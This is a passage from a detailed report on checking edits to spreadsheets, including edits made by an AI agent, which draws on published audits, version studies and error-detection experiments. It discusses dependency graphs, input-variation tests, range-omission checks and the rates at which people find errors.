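- The rate cut, applied to the extra 20, adds 20 × 0.05 = 1.

That last 1 appears only when both edits are made, so there is no more reason to attribute it to the sales figure than to the tax rate.

Dividing the whole 27.5 between the two edits requires a rule. Applying the sales edit first attributes 15 to sales and 12.5 to the rate cut. Applying the rate cut first attributes 16 to sales and 11.5 to the rate cut. Averaging over the two orders, a method known in game theory as the Shapley value, gives 15.5 and 12. Dividing the joint effect of 1 in proportion to the separate effects gives about 15.57 and 11.93. All these splits add up to 27.5, and nothing in the workbook favours one over another. Averaging has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on which edit comes first in the list, but it doesn't show what caused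 the 1. The safest report gives the separate effects of 15 and 11.5 and the joint effect of 1.

Joint effects arise when formulas multiply edited values together or contain conditions, such as a higher tax rate above some threshold. If the second edit had raised South's sales instead, there would be no joint effect. The two effects on the after-tax figure would add up, because the total is a sum and the tax rate stays the same.

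The method takes a lot of computation when there are many edits. Ten edits have 1,024 combinations, counting the one with no edits. Some combinations also make no sense, such as a new formula without the new row it refers to. A tool can reduce the work by treating related edits, such as West's six new cells, as one. It can also put all the changed data in one group and all the changed formulas in another. That takes only four versions of the workbook and is enough to answer Hunt's question about data and calculations.

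### Changes that move no number

Suppose the only change to the original budget is the hard-coded 80 in F3. No result changes, so the method above gives the edit an effect of zero. But the edit removes four of the graph's 17 links, the ones from South's quarters to its annual figure, so those quarters no longer feed anything.

Chen and Chan (2008), in *Visual Checking of Spreadsheets*, call this error a "broken link" and propose a tool that exposes it by colouring each cell according to its links. Input cells have dependents but no precedents, output cells have precedents but no dependents, processing cells have both, and standalone cells have neither. In their example, someone types 10,000 over the formula for profit before tax, and the revenue and cost cells above it change to the standalone colour.

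The same colouring would expose both faults in the agent's West edit. South's four quarters would be coloured as standalone and F3 as an input, while the sums for North and East are processing cells. West's sum in F5 would be coloured as an output, as if it were a final result, because the total doesn't use it. The reviewer would still have to know which colours to expect, and headings and labels are normally standalone too.

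Another way to expose the broken link is to give both versions the same changed input and see whether they still agree. Raise South's first quarter by 10 in the original budget and in the copy with the hard-coded 80:

| | Original | Copy with 80 in F3 |
|---|---|---|
| South Q1 | 30 | 30 |
| South, year | 90 | 80 |
| Total | 240 | 230 |
| After tax | 180 | 172.5 |

The two versions showed identical results before the test but differed in three places after it. Software developers call this kind of comparison differential testing. Hunt briefly mentions a similar comparison program, which highlights differences in values "from identical input data", as one way for businesses to limit the risk of spreadsheet changes.

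A program could run the test. It would work on copies of both files, change one entered value in each, recalculate, record which matching results differ, and restore the old value before moving on. The budget has 13 numbers to try, of which South's four would reveal the fault. In a larger workbook, the program can narrow the choice by following the links backwards from each edited formula, in both the old and new dependency graphs, to find the inputs that could matter. The old graph is essential here because F3 has no precedents in the new one.

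West's quarterly sales appear only in the new version, so the program has no earlier values to compare them with. It can still raise one of them by 10 and recalculate. West's own sum rises to 50 but the total stays at 230, so the reviewer can see that the total doesn't include West's sales.

### What the test can miss

The main weakness of comparing two versions by changing their inputs is that poorly chosen inputs can miss a fault. If an agent changes the after-tax formula to =F5*0.75, the two versions will agree for any sales figures and differ only when someone changes the tax rate. If a formula applies a surcharge to totals above 300, raising one quarter by 10 may not trigger it. Changing several inputs at once can also hide a fault. If one of South's quarters rises by 10 and another falls by 10, both versions show the same total. It helps to change one input at a time, by both small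 and large amounts, and to try values on either side of any threshold.

Volatile functions such as RANDBETWEEN and TODAY cause false differences. The tester can replace the function with the same fixed number or date in both copies. Recalculating both versions before changing any inputs also helps, because it shows which cells already differ. According to Microsoft, Ctrl+Alt+F9 forces a full recalculation of all open workbooks in Excel, which prevents a file set to manual calculation from keeping old results.

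Links to other workbooks can also make results differ for reasons unrelated to the edit. For example, one version might read an updated exchange rate from another file while the other still uses the rate it last saved. Both versions should use the same saved values for all data from outside the workbook.

Edits are harder to trace through circular references. A loan model may calculate interest from an average balance that includes the interest. Microsoft explains that Excel can't calculate such a formula by default, but a user can turn on iteration, which repeats the calculation until it meets a numeric condition or reaches a limit. Each round starts from the previous result, so the final figure may depend on what was in the cells when the test began. Both versions therefore need the same starting values and iteration settings.

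A difference doesn't show which version is right. If the agent's task was to correct a formula, the new version should differ from the old one. A mistake that is in both versions won't show up as a difference.

### Cells left out of a range

Comparing the two graphs wouldn't reveal the problem with the West total, because the link from West's sum to the total is missing from both. A tool has to infer from the layout that the link should exist.

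A simple check examines the cells just beyond the ends of each range in a formula. For the total's range, F2:F4, those are F1, which contains the heading "Year", and F5, which contains West's sum. The check ignores F1 because it contains text and flags F5. When a range is one cell wide, the check should examine only the cells beyond its ends. Otherwise it would also flag the fourth-quarter figures next to F2:F4 in column E, which don't belong in the total.

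Excel's green-triangle warning uses a similar rule, which Microsoft's *Detect formula errors in Excel* lists as "Formulas which omit cells in a region". Microsoft says the rule is on by default, but Hurst found that it doesn't count neighbouring cells that contain formulas. A view for reviewing edits should include those cells, and should give extra weight to one like West's sum, which does the same calculation as the cells inside the range. To prevent such omissions, Hurst recommends an Excel Table, a range with a defined structure. If the annual figures were a Table column, the total should expand to include a new row at the bottom, even one containing formulas.

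The check raises a false alarm whenever the neighbouring cell is meant to be left out. If the budget had last year's total, 210, in the row between East and this year's total, the check would flag a formula that correctly omits it. Including it would give the wrong total, 440. An average of the last three quarters omits the first quarter on purpose. Excel treats a heading such as 2026 as a number, although it's a label. In the Microsoft forum thread *How do I suppress error flags for "Inconsistent Formula" and "Formula omits adjacent cells"*, a user had different rows of a column for different purposes and got the warning again each time the formula moved. In another thread, *Help with a formula* (2025), someone whose formulas worked as intended had to dismiss the warning one cell at a time. The advice there was to turn the rule off, which would also remove warnings about real omissions.

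The dependency graph can remove some of these alarms. If the budget's total were =SUM(B2:E4), the annual sums in column F would be just outside the range. Those sums already depend on the cells inside it, so including them would count the same sales twice. A tool can safely ignore neighbouring cells that depend on the range in this way.

Having two versions helps even more. In the old budget, the cell just below F2:F4 was the total. In the new one, it is West's sum, which the edit added. A tool that flags only neighbours that are new since the last version would flag West's sum but not last year's total, which somebody has presumably already considered. However, it would miss any omissions that were already in the old version.

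*ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018) describes an Excel tool of the same name that looks for breaks in the pattern of formulas. In a real timesheet from the paper, the first employee's total covers four weeks, but the next five employees' totals leave out Week 4 and are short by 155.33 hours altogether. The tool divides the sheet into blocks of cells with the same pattern of relative references, then looks for small changes to formulas that would make the layout simpler, in this case by making all six totals match. Only the first employee's formula was correct, so a tool that always changed formulas to match the majority would have spread the error.

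Barowy and colleagues tested ExceLint on 70 workbooks. The median precision (the share of warnings that were real errors) and the median recall (the share of real errors that it found) were both 100%, and the median running time was 5 seconds. A median of 100% means that the tool scored perfectly on that measure for at least half of the workbooks, but it doesn't show how badly the tool did on the rest. The West total would be a hard case for this approach because it is the only total in the budget, so there are no similar totals to compare it with.

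### Experiments with dependency displays

Excel can draw arrows from a selected cell to its dependents, or from its precedents to the cell. Chan (2004), in *Spreadsheet Visualization Effects on Error Correction*, tested whether such arrows help people correct errors. The participants were 96 computing undergraduates in three groups: 33 had no aid, 30 had arrows, and 33 had arrows and colours marking inputs, processing cells, outputs and standalone cells. Everyone worked through four spreadsheets, each small enough to fit on one screen. Each spreadsheet appeared four times, with a different seeded error each time: missing data, wrong data, a missing reference or a wrong reference.

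The group with arrows corrected errors significantly more accurately than the group without any aid, and did better on all four types of error. Adding colours didn't clearly help, since the group that had them did not differ significantly in overall accuracy from either of the others. It had the highest accuracy on wrong references but the lowest on missing ones, which is discouraging for the West total, where the error is a missing reference. Chan gives the statistical tests but not the share of errors each group corrected, so it's hard to say how much difference the arrows would make in practice.

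Chan also summarises two experiments by Davis from 1996. In one, people identified dependent cells better with arrows or a separate flowchart than without a tool, and the two tools did about equally well. In the other, arrows were no better for debugging than the plain lists of precedents and dependents in Excel 3.0. Knowing which cells are linked seems to help, whether or not the links are drawn. Chen and Chan describe the arrows as the best of Davis's tools, but the results Chan reports don't show this.

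There is less evidence from people at work. Roy and Hermans reviewed five proposed displays in *Dependence Tracing Techniques for Spreadsheets* and found that researchers had properly tested only one with professional users. Another animated the flow of data through the sheet but ran smoothly only up to 400 cells. Staff at a Dutch financial company found Excel's arrows inadequate, partly because they had to request them cell by cell.

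The display that researchers did test with professionals draws a workbook as a diagram at three levels: sheets, blocks of cells and individual formulas. They evaluated it with 27 users and nine workbooks, the largest with 503,050 cells. *Breviz* (Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2011) describes a later version of the tool and illustrates it with a professor's workbook for exam grades. The diagram shows that the sheet of data from the university's grading system isn't linked to any other sheet, so updating it won't change anyone's grade. Users said that the formula-level diagram saved them a great deal of time, but these were comments rather than measurements. Hermans and colleagues had not yet thoroughly evaluated whether the diagrams help people find errors.

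Chan's participants and the users of Breviz looked at one version of a workbook at a time. A display for a reviewer with two versions could also draw the links that an edit removed, such as the four that ran from South's quarters to F3. West's missing link would need different treatment, perhaps a dotted arrow from F5 to the total, and the reviewer would decide whether it belongs there.

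## Audits and saved versions of working spreadsheets

The two faults in the West edit are fictional. The main evidence of how often such faults occur in practice comes from field audits, in which someone inspects spreadsheets that an organisation uses and counts the errors.

### Who inspected which spreadsheets

*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes the audits published up to then. Davies and Ikin examined 19 spreadsheets from ten organisations. Cragg and King had one auditor spend about two hours on each of 20 spreadsheets from ten companies. Dent reported on a mining company where people had often typed numbers over formulas. Britain's tax agency, HM Customs and Excise, inspected the spreadsheets of small businesses.

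Some later audits were more thorough. Hicks reported on an audit at the telephone company NYNEX, where teams of three inspected a large capital-budgeting spreadsheet and had access to its developer. Lukasik rebuilt two spreadsheets in a financial modelling language. Clermont and colleagues ran their own auditing software on three large workbooks from one firm's accounting department, and counted an irregularity as an error only if the workbook's developer agreed. The accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG inspected 23 and 22 spreadsheets respectively. Lawrence and Lee reported on 30 project-finance models that the consultancy Mercer had audited.

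| Audit | Spreadsheets | What counted | Share with errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Ikin, 1987 | 19 | "Major" errors | 21% | – |
| Tax agency, 1992 | 273 | Errors that raised the tax due | 11% | – |
| Cragg and King, 1993 | 20 | Errors found in about two hours | 25% | – |
| Dent, 1995 | – | Numbers typed over formulas | About 30% | – |
| Hicks, 1995 | 1 | Errors found by teams of three | 100% | 1.2% |
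| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | Results off by at least 5% | 91% | – |
| KPMG, 1997 | 22 | "Major" errors | 91% | – |
| Lukasik, 1998 | 2 | Errors found by rebuilding | 100% | 2.2% and 2.5% |
| Tax agency, 2000 | 7 | Errors that raised the tax due | 86% | 0.4% |
| Clermont and colleagues, 2002 | 3 | Errors the developer accepted | 100% | 3.0% |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2004 | 30 | Issues raised on first drafts | 100% | 6.9% |

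The percentages measure different things. Of the 19 spreadsheets Davies and Ikin audited, four had major errors, five had no errors, and the other ten presumably had minor ones. The share with errors is therefore 21% if only major errors count and 74% if minor ones count too. Among the cell error rates, the tax agency's 0.4% is a share of all formula cells, while Lawrence and Lee's 6.9% is a share of distinct formulas, which counts a formula and its copies once. Clermont's 3.0% is an average across workbooks with rates of 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%. Only 241 of the 1,832 faulty cells he found made a number wrong.

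Lawrence and Lee's rate is the highest and the easiest to misread. Their models had an average of 2,182 distinct formulas, and the auditors raised issues with the developers about 6.9% of them. Nobody has reported how many of these issues were errors. The audits were also of first drafts, which the developers revised six times on average before completing the models. Louise Pryor points out that the smallest model had issues in more than a fifth of its formulas, the worst rate of all, so complexity alone doesn't explain the errors.

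### Where the 90% figure comes from

ICAEW's *How to review a spreadsheet* cites a "common statistic" that as many as 90% of spreadsheets contain a mistake. Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) gives a similar figure, but only for some of the audits it covers. The audits together covered 367 spreadsheets and found errors in 24%. Most of the spreadsheets, 273, came from the tax agency, which counted only errors that cost the business more tax. Panko considered most of the older methods unlikely to catch a majority of errors and gave a separate figure for audits from 1997 onwards. Of the 54 spreadsheets in those audits, 49 (91%) had errors. A later update added one spreadsheet from Hicks, three from Clermont and 30 from Lawrence and Lee, which brought the total to 88 and the share with errors to 94%.

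The 91% figure describes 54 files, 45 of them from two accounting firms. These files are not a random sample of spreadsheets, and Pryor explains that selection could bias the figure either way. Auditors may get the most important models, which people have handled with the most care, or the ones that somebody already suspects. The tax agency's procedure lets an auditor stop early if serious errors seem unlikely, so its full inspections concentrate on risky files. Auditors also miss errors, which would make the true share higher.

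Powell and colleagues add that three of the seven sources behind the 94% are unpublished, and that most contain little or no explanation of how errors were defined or found. They have even less confidence in the 5.2% average cell error rate from the same sources, because Lawrence and Lee's models make up 30 of the 43 spreadsheets used to calculate it. Without those models, the average is 1.3%.

A 2024 press item, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors*, presents the 94% figure as the result of new research. That research, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023), is a review of published papers, not an audit. The figure appears in its introduction, with a citation to earlier work, and refers to spreadsheets with faults, not critical errors.

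### The Dartmouth audits

The best-documented audits come from the Tuck School of Business at Dartmouth College. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) describe a written inspection procedure and its results on 50 spreadsheets in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*. They developed the procedure on more than 100 files, some from the web and others from organisations such as consulting companies, a bank and an energy company. All were complete and had been in use for some time, but the sample was not random.

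The auditors were students or recent graduates in business or engineering. They had several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training in the procedure, but no access to the people who had built the spreadsheets. The procedure has eleven steps, which amount to this:

1. Run two auditing programs, XL Analyst and Spreadsheet Professional, and record the results.
2. Write down the purpose of the workbook and of each sheet, and list the Excel functions in use.
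3. Follow up XL Analyst's warnings, for example about circular references or numbers stored as text.
4. Study Spreadsheet Professional's map of each sheet, which marks every cell as a label, a number or a formula and shows which formulas are copies.
5. Follow up the results of its 25 automatic tests, such as the one for formulas that refer to blank cells.
6. Read all the formulas not yet checked.
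7. Change some inputs and see how the results respond.
8. Rate the design of the workbook and record the time taken.

The auditors counted errors by instance. If someone copied a sum with the wrong range into three more cells, that was one instance with four error cells.

| Type of error | Instances | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding: a number inside a formula | 182 | 2,111 |
| Reference: a formula refers to the wrong cells | 159 | 1,074 |
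| Logic: a formula does the wrong calculation | 106 | 1,389 |
| Copy and paste: a formula goes wrong in copying | 17 | 206 |
| Omission: a formula leaves something out | 13 | 65 |
| Data input: the data is wrong | 6 | 10 |
| All | 483 | 4,855 |

The auditors found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets (94%). Cells with errors made up 1.79% of the 270,722 formulas, and the 47 spreadsheets had a median of seven error instances. The largest category was hard-coding, where a number is typed directly into a formula, which may do no harm until somebody needs to change the number. Without that category, the share of formulas with errors falls to 1.0%.

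The maps led to 44% of the instances, the automatic tests to 34%, and reading the remaining formulas to 18%. Reading came late in the procedure, so fewer errors were left to find. The maps rarely gave false alarms, because they draw attention to cells that break a pattern, such as the 80 in F3. The automatic tests gave 62,719 warnings, 90% of which were false, and still missed 64% of the error cells.

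Changing inputs was relatively ineffective, partly because the auditors often couldn't tell inputs from results. This counts somewhat against the input test described in the previous section, although the auditors had only one version of each file and so had no earlier results to compare with.

An audit took 3.25 hours on average. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) suggests this may have been too short to find all the errors, especially the kinds that software can't detect, and notes that the Dartmouth group never claimed to have found them all. The 1.79% may therefore understate the errors in the files, although it may also overstate how many formulas give wrong answers.

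A second Dartmouth audit dealt with both problems better by involving the developers. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) asked volunteers in five organisations to supply 25 spreadsheets that they had built and understood well. Two researchers audited each file separately, pooled their findings and discussed every issue with the developer. They then corrected each confirmed error and measured how much the most important affected result changed.

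The researchers raised 381 issues, of which 117 were errors, and 70 of those errors changed a number. The other 47 had no effect, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell had the same value as the right one. Of the 25 files, 16 (64%) had a confirmed error and 11 (44%) had one that changed a number. Many effects were small, but the largest was more than $110 million. The shares of files with errors are lower than in the first audit, partly because the researchers ignored most hard-coding this time.

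Fewer than a third of the issues were errors. If the same were true of Lawrence and Lee's models, their 6.9% would fall to about 2%. This estimate is rough, because those models were first drafts and had different auditors, but it shows how much the figure could depend on whether it counts issues or only errors.

### From one formula to a whole workbook

A rate of 1% or 2% sounds harmless, but it adds up. Suppose that each formula has a chance *p* of being wrong, and that one formula being wrong doesn't affect the chances of the others. A workbook with *n* formulas is free of errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so it has at least one error with probability

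1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1%, the budget's five formulas have a 4.9% chance of containing an error. The chance rises quickly in larger workbooks.

| Error rate per formula | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 200 formulas | 1,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 10% | 33% | 55% | 98% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 72% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

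Pryor calculates that if 1% of distinct formulas contain an error, a workbook with 150 to 350 of them has a 78% to 97% chance of containing at least one error, which is reasonably consistent with the audits.

The independence assumption is wrong in at least two ways, and both make the answer too high. First, copies of a formula tend to be right or wrong together. The median Dartmouth workbook had 1,294 formulas. At an error rate of 1.79% per cell, it would almost certainly contain an error. But each instance of error covered ten cells on average, so there was one instance for every 560 formulas. At that rate, the chance of at least one error is about 90%. Pryor also avoids treating every copy as a separate chance of error, by counting distinct formulas.

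Second, some people and organisations make far more errors than others. Suppose that half of all workbooks have no errors and the other half have an error rate of 2%. The average rate is 1%, for which the table gives a 63% chance of an error in a workbook of 100 formulas, but only 43% of such workbooks would have one. For workbooks of the same size, uneven rates always make the share with errors lower than the average rate suggests, because more of the errors occur in workbooks that already have some.

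There is good evidence that error rates differ between organisations. Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, noticed that one of the five organisations in the second Dartmouth audit, a small consulting company, supplied five files with no errors. If a quarter of all files are clean and the files are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 1,000. Croll picked out the company after seeing the results, and the chance that at least one of the five organisations would do so well is nearer 1 in 200, but this is still unlikely to be luck. Another organisation supplied two clean files, one with 22 errors and one with 44.

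### Faults, severity and Panko's reply

People who disagree about how common errors are may be counting different things. Poon and colleagues use standard engineering terms to distinguish a mistake (something a person does), a fault (the resulting flaw in the spreadsheet) and a failure (a visibly wrong result). In the budget, the West total has both a fault and a failure, while the 80 in F3 is a fault that hasn't yet caused a failure. Coopers & Lybrand's 5% threshold would include the total, which is 15% too low, but not F3, which Dent would have counted.

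Counting only serious errors changes the results even more. Experienced spreadsheet auditors interviewed by Panko in 2003 estimated that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors. The Dartmouth group also hypothesized that devastating errors are rare. Some of the developers in its study already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but were content because it gave the right answer. The formula in F3 also gave the right answer until South's sales changed. The most important spreadsheets were not always the best made. One of the best files in the second audit scheduled nurses and doctors, where an error would have mattered little, while a financial firm's workbooks for tax liabilities in the billions were complicated and full of errors.

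In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) replies to people who find the high error rates hard to believe. Panko argues that they trust their own experience, which is a poor guide because people notice few of the errors they make. Finding and fixing some errors makes them more confident, though they don't know how many are left. In an experiment Panko reported in 2000, the median developer put the chance of having made an error at 10%, but 86% had made one. When Panko told the class this and asked who thought they were among the 14% who had made no errors, well over half raised their hands.

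Panko also argues that the rates are what research on human error would predict. Around 10,000 inspections of program code in industry found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines, depending on the collection. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone to build spreadsheets made errors in 3.9% of cells on average. As a chain of calculations gets longer, even much lower error rates soon make a wrong final result likely.

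This is a strong argument against the view that careful people rarely make errors. It is less convincing about finished workbooks, because people correct some errors while testing and using a workbook. Panko's own figures for software suggest that 0.1% to 0.3% of lines still contain errors after several rounds of testing. Even at 0.1%, the calculation gives a 63% chance of an error in a workbook with 1,000 distinct formulas, so the argument holds at a much lower error rate. But it doesn't show how many errors matter. Panko treats an error almost anywhere as likely to spoil a final result, whereas 47 of the 117 errors in the second Dartmouth audit had no effect on any number.

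### From errors to edits

Audits inspect one version of a workbook and count its errors, so they can't show how often an edit introduces an error, which a person reviewing an AI agent's changes would like to know. If a workbook has seven errors after three years of monthly updates, all seven may date from the first day. Powell and colleagues say they could rarely tell whether a wrong formula came from sloppy typing, a lack of knowledge or a later user's change. An auditor who opened the new budget would see the 80 in F3 but not the formula the agent replaced.

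Reusing and modifying spreadsheets appears to be risky. Caulkins and colleagues interviewed 45 managers, who mentioned errors inherited from reused spreadsheets more often than any other kind except inaccurate data. Teo and Tan had students build a spreadsheet and then change some of its parameters. In the second round, only 13 of 70 students corrected any of their earlier errors, and the total number of errors rose. Powell's group summarises both studies in its literature review.

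Many people also edit spreadsheets alone. The Spreadsheet Engineering Research Project's *Results of On-line Survey of Spreadsheet Usage* (2006), from the same Dartmouth group, covers 1,597 people reached through seven organisations. Asked how they typically worked with spreadsheets, 81.1% said by themselves, 16.3% in a team of two or three, and 2.6% in a larger team. Among those who created spreadsheets, 77.3% did so independently. Yet only 11.5% of creators kept their spreadsheets for personal use, and about a third of respondents said that users modified the models over time. Just 2.9% knew of auditing software in use at their organisation.

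The survey suggests that an edit often reached other users before anyone but its author had looked at the formulas. However, it didn't ask directly whether a colleague later checked the spreadsheets of people who worked alone. The survey is also 20 years old, and 74% of respondents had a master's degree. Today more people may edit a shared file together.

Of the respondents, 42.2% saved a model with a version number when they shared it, 38.5% recorded the date, and 30.7% used no version control. Where old copies survive, researchers can compare them to see the edits directly.

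### Three years of versions at Alliander

Jansen, Hermans and Tazelaar (2018), in *Detecting and Predicting Evolution in Spreadsheets*, studied 73 saved spreadsheet versions from Alliander, a Dutch company that runs electricity and gas networks. The versions form two series, each covering about three years. One has 35 versions of a monthly report on failures in the gas network, and the other has 38 of a similar analysis for the medium-voltage electricity grid.

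The creators put the files in order. The researchers then compared each version with the next using FormulaMatch, which works only with distinct formulas. It scores the similarity of two formulas by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, along with properties such as their results and the number of cells that depend on them. It then pairs old and new formulas using a procedure that Gale and Shapley devised for assigning applicants to colleges. The program tries each new formula with the old one it most resembles. If two new formulas match the same old one, the program keeps the closer match and tries the other new formula with its next closest match. Any new formula left unpaired counts as added, and any old one as deleted. The researchers inspected all the changes by hand and then interviewed the creators.

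| | Gas network | Electricity grid |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 35 | 38 |
| Changes to distinct formulas | 617 | 76 |
| Distinct formulas changed | 62 | 18 |

The gas report grew from 8 distinct formulas to 87. Of the 62 formulas that changed, about half changed one to four times and the rest 13 to 20 times. The frequent changes began with version 15, after the creator had added formulas that needed adjusting whenever a new month's data arrived. There were 25 of these at first and later 30. In the electricity workbook, two formulas needed a new forecast range every month, and four had the year typed into them.

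In version 19 of the gas report, the share of formulas that changed dropped from 32% to zero because the creator had added the new month's data but forgotten to adjust the formulas. A comparison of versions 18 and 19 would show new data and no changed formulas, so the update would look unusually safe. As with the West total, nobody had touched the formulas that needed attention. But here the earlier versions contain evidence a tool could use, because the same formulas had changed every month since version 15. One suggestion from the interviews was a list of frequently changed formulas that the creator could use as a checklist for each update.

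The history also shows that complicated formulas aren't necessarily the ones that change. The gas report's creator considered the forecast formulas the hardest part of the workbook, but they accounted for only 3 of the 617 changes. In the electricity workbook, the most complicated formulas didn't change at all. A reviewer who checked only the difficult formulas in these two workbooks would have missed nearly all the edits.

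The creators said they had mostly changed formulas to meet new requests from users or to make the workbook easier to maintain. The researchers also found corrections of earlier errors, which nobody had mentioned in the interviews. They don't report what share of the changes introduced errors. The study covers only two workbooks, both monthly reports at one company, and a model for a single deal would probably change differently.

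### Recovering versions from Enron's files

Most companies don't have such an orderly series of saved versions. Enron's email archive contains more than 15,000 spreadsheets, but nothing reliably identifies which ones are versions of the same workbook. An earlier collection, VEnron, grouped files whose names matched, ignoring dates and version numbers. This method fails when somebody changes the naming pattern.

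*SpreadCluster* (Xu, Dou and colleagues, 2017) describes a program of the same name that groups files by their contents instead. The program extracts table headings and sheet names, leaving out dates and numbers because these often change between versions. It scores how similar the headings on two sheets are, giving more weight to headings that are rare elsewhere. Two sheets match if they score at least 0.60 out of 1 and their names share a keyword. Two workbooks count as similar if at least 33% of all their sheets have a match. The program adds a workbook to a group if any workbook already there is similar, so it can follow a workbook through many small changes even if the last version looks nothing like the first.

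Xu and colleagues learned these thresholds from a corrected copy of VEnron, then ran SpreadCluster on the whole Enron collection and checked the results by hand. Of its 1,561 groups, 1,226 (78.5%) were exactly right, compared with 59.8% of the groups based on file names. Combining the checked groups from both methods gave 1,609 groups with 12,254 files. SpreadCluster had found 70.7% of these groups exactly, and the file-name method 48.7%. The 70.7% figure is probably too high, because a group that both methods missed wouldn't be on the list. The researchers also had to judge the groups themselves because they couldn't ask the people who made the files.

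One recovered series contains an incomplete edit. An Enron employee reused the June 2000 sheet of gas storage volumes to make the one for July. Some formulas divided a monthly amount by 30 to get the daily amount, and others multiplied a daily amount by 30 to get the monthly one. For July, every 30 had to become 31. The employee changed all the formulas except the one in E15, which remained =D15/30.

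D15 contained zero, so E15 correctly showed zero. If someone had entered 52,700, the monthly figure in another row, E15 would have shown about 1,757 a day instead of 1,700. A list of changed formulas would omit E15 because it hadn't changed. The formula blocks described earlier wouldn't help much either, since the cells directly above and below E15 contain typed zeros rather than formulas to compare it with. A better check would detect that the other formulas had all changed from 30 to 31 and list any that still contained 30.

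The fault stayed in the later versions until somebody reorganised the sheet for September, a month in which 30 was the right number again.

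## Experiments on finding errors by reading

Cell E15 in Enron's July gas sheet still divided by 30, and anyone who selected it could have seen this. Audits can't show how often readers catch such errors, because nobody knows how many the auditors missed. Researchers therefore plant errors in a workbook, ask people to look for them, and count how many they find.

### The share of errors found

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta, Abraham and colleagues gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two errors. On average, participants found about 55% of the errors, although the researchers considered the errors simple and conspicuous. The accountants were better at finding accounting errors. People with spreadsheet expertise worked faster than novices but found no more of the formula errors.

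In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko had 60 undergraduates search one spreadsheet for eight errors and tried to keep them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* reports that Warren Anderson's 65 participants in 2004, who had an average of 6.8 years' experience of spreadsheets, found 37% of 15 errors.

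The largest of these experiments, by Howe and Simkin in 2006, had 228 students. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, adapted its workbook, which has three sheets for a construction company's payroll, office expenses and five-year projections. They seeded 42 errors and asked 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students to correct them directly in the cells. The professionals, most of them accountants, had no time limit and took 28 minutes on average, while the students had a 60-minute class and averaged 36 minutes.

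| Kind of error | Number seeded | Professionals | Students | Howe and Simkin's students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% | 54% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| Rule violation | 4 | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Clerical | 4 | 17% | 11% | 66% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% | 67% |

A rule violation breaks a company policy listed in the instructions, such as who can receive overtime pay. Clerical errors are mistakes such as misspellings. Howe and Simkin used a slightly different set of errors, including ten clerical ones, and told their students there might be spelling mistakes. That probably explains most of the gap in the clerical row, since Bishop and McDaid's professionals mostly thought such errors irrelevant. The overall 67% is higher than three of the four figures above it, so it may be a different kind of average.

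The professionals' lead on formula errors conflicts with the 1993 result. Bishop and McDaid suggest this is because Galletta's participants had rated their own expertise. But the two groups in the newer experiment also worked under different conditions, and only 13 professionals took part.

Panko averaged the results of nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, and got a detection rate of 60%. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) compares spreadsheet inspection with proofreading. People proofreading text catch 85% to 95% of typing errors that produce a non-word, such as "ther", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word. Most wrong formulas are like real-word errors, because the cell still displays an ordinary number.

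### Inspecting in groups

After Panko's 60 students had inspected the spreadsheet alone, they inspected it again in 20 groups of three. The groups found 83% of the errors, but no group found an error that its members had all missed when working alone. One group left out an error that a member had caught earlier.

If every error were equally easy to find and people missed errors independently, three people who each find 63% would together find

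1 − (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 95%

The groups fell well short of that, mainly because some errors are harder to find than others, so people tend to miss the same ones. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each person has a 90% chance of finding each easy error and a 36% chance of finding each hard one. Each person would still find 63% on average, but three people together would find only about 87%.

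Bishop and McDaid got a similar result without meetings. They pooled the corrections of every possible group of three students and found that, on average, a group had corrected 81% of the errors. A second and third reviewer therefore help a good deal, and they can probably work separately, as long as somebody combines their lists carefully.

### Seeing the formulas

*Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996) tested whether people find more errors when they can see the formulas. In the experiment, 113 MBA students looked for eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet. Four groups had the spreadsheet on paper or on screen, with or without its formulas. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type under its result.

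The students found about half of the errors, and those who could refer to the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers. The special printout didn't help them find errors either, though it seemed to reduce how many correct cells they reported as wrong. The students using paper found more errors than those using a screen but took longer.

The experiment shows that giving people formulas isn't enough to make them find more errors, though formulas can still be useful to a reviewer. If all eight errors made some number wrong, a careful reader could find them without formulas. In the West edit, a reader can add up the four regions and see that the total is too low, but can't find the hard-coded 80 by arithmetic.

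Making formulas easier to read can even make their errors harder to find. Excel lets users name a cell or range, so a formula can use names, as in =GriffinPayRate*GriffinRegularHours, instead of cell addresses. In *An Exploratory Analysis of the Impact of Named Ranges*, McKeever, McDaid and Bishop (2009) rewrote the formulas in the construction company's workbook with names, kept the 42 errors, and gave it to 21 computing students without a time limit. They compared the results with those of Bishop and McDaid's 34 students, who had worked with ordinary references.

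| Kind of formula error | Number seeded | With names | With ordinary references |
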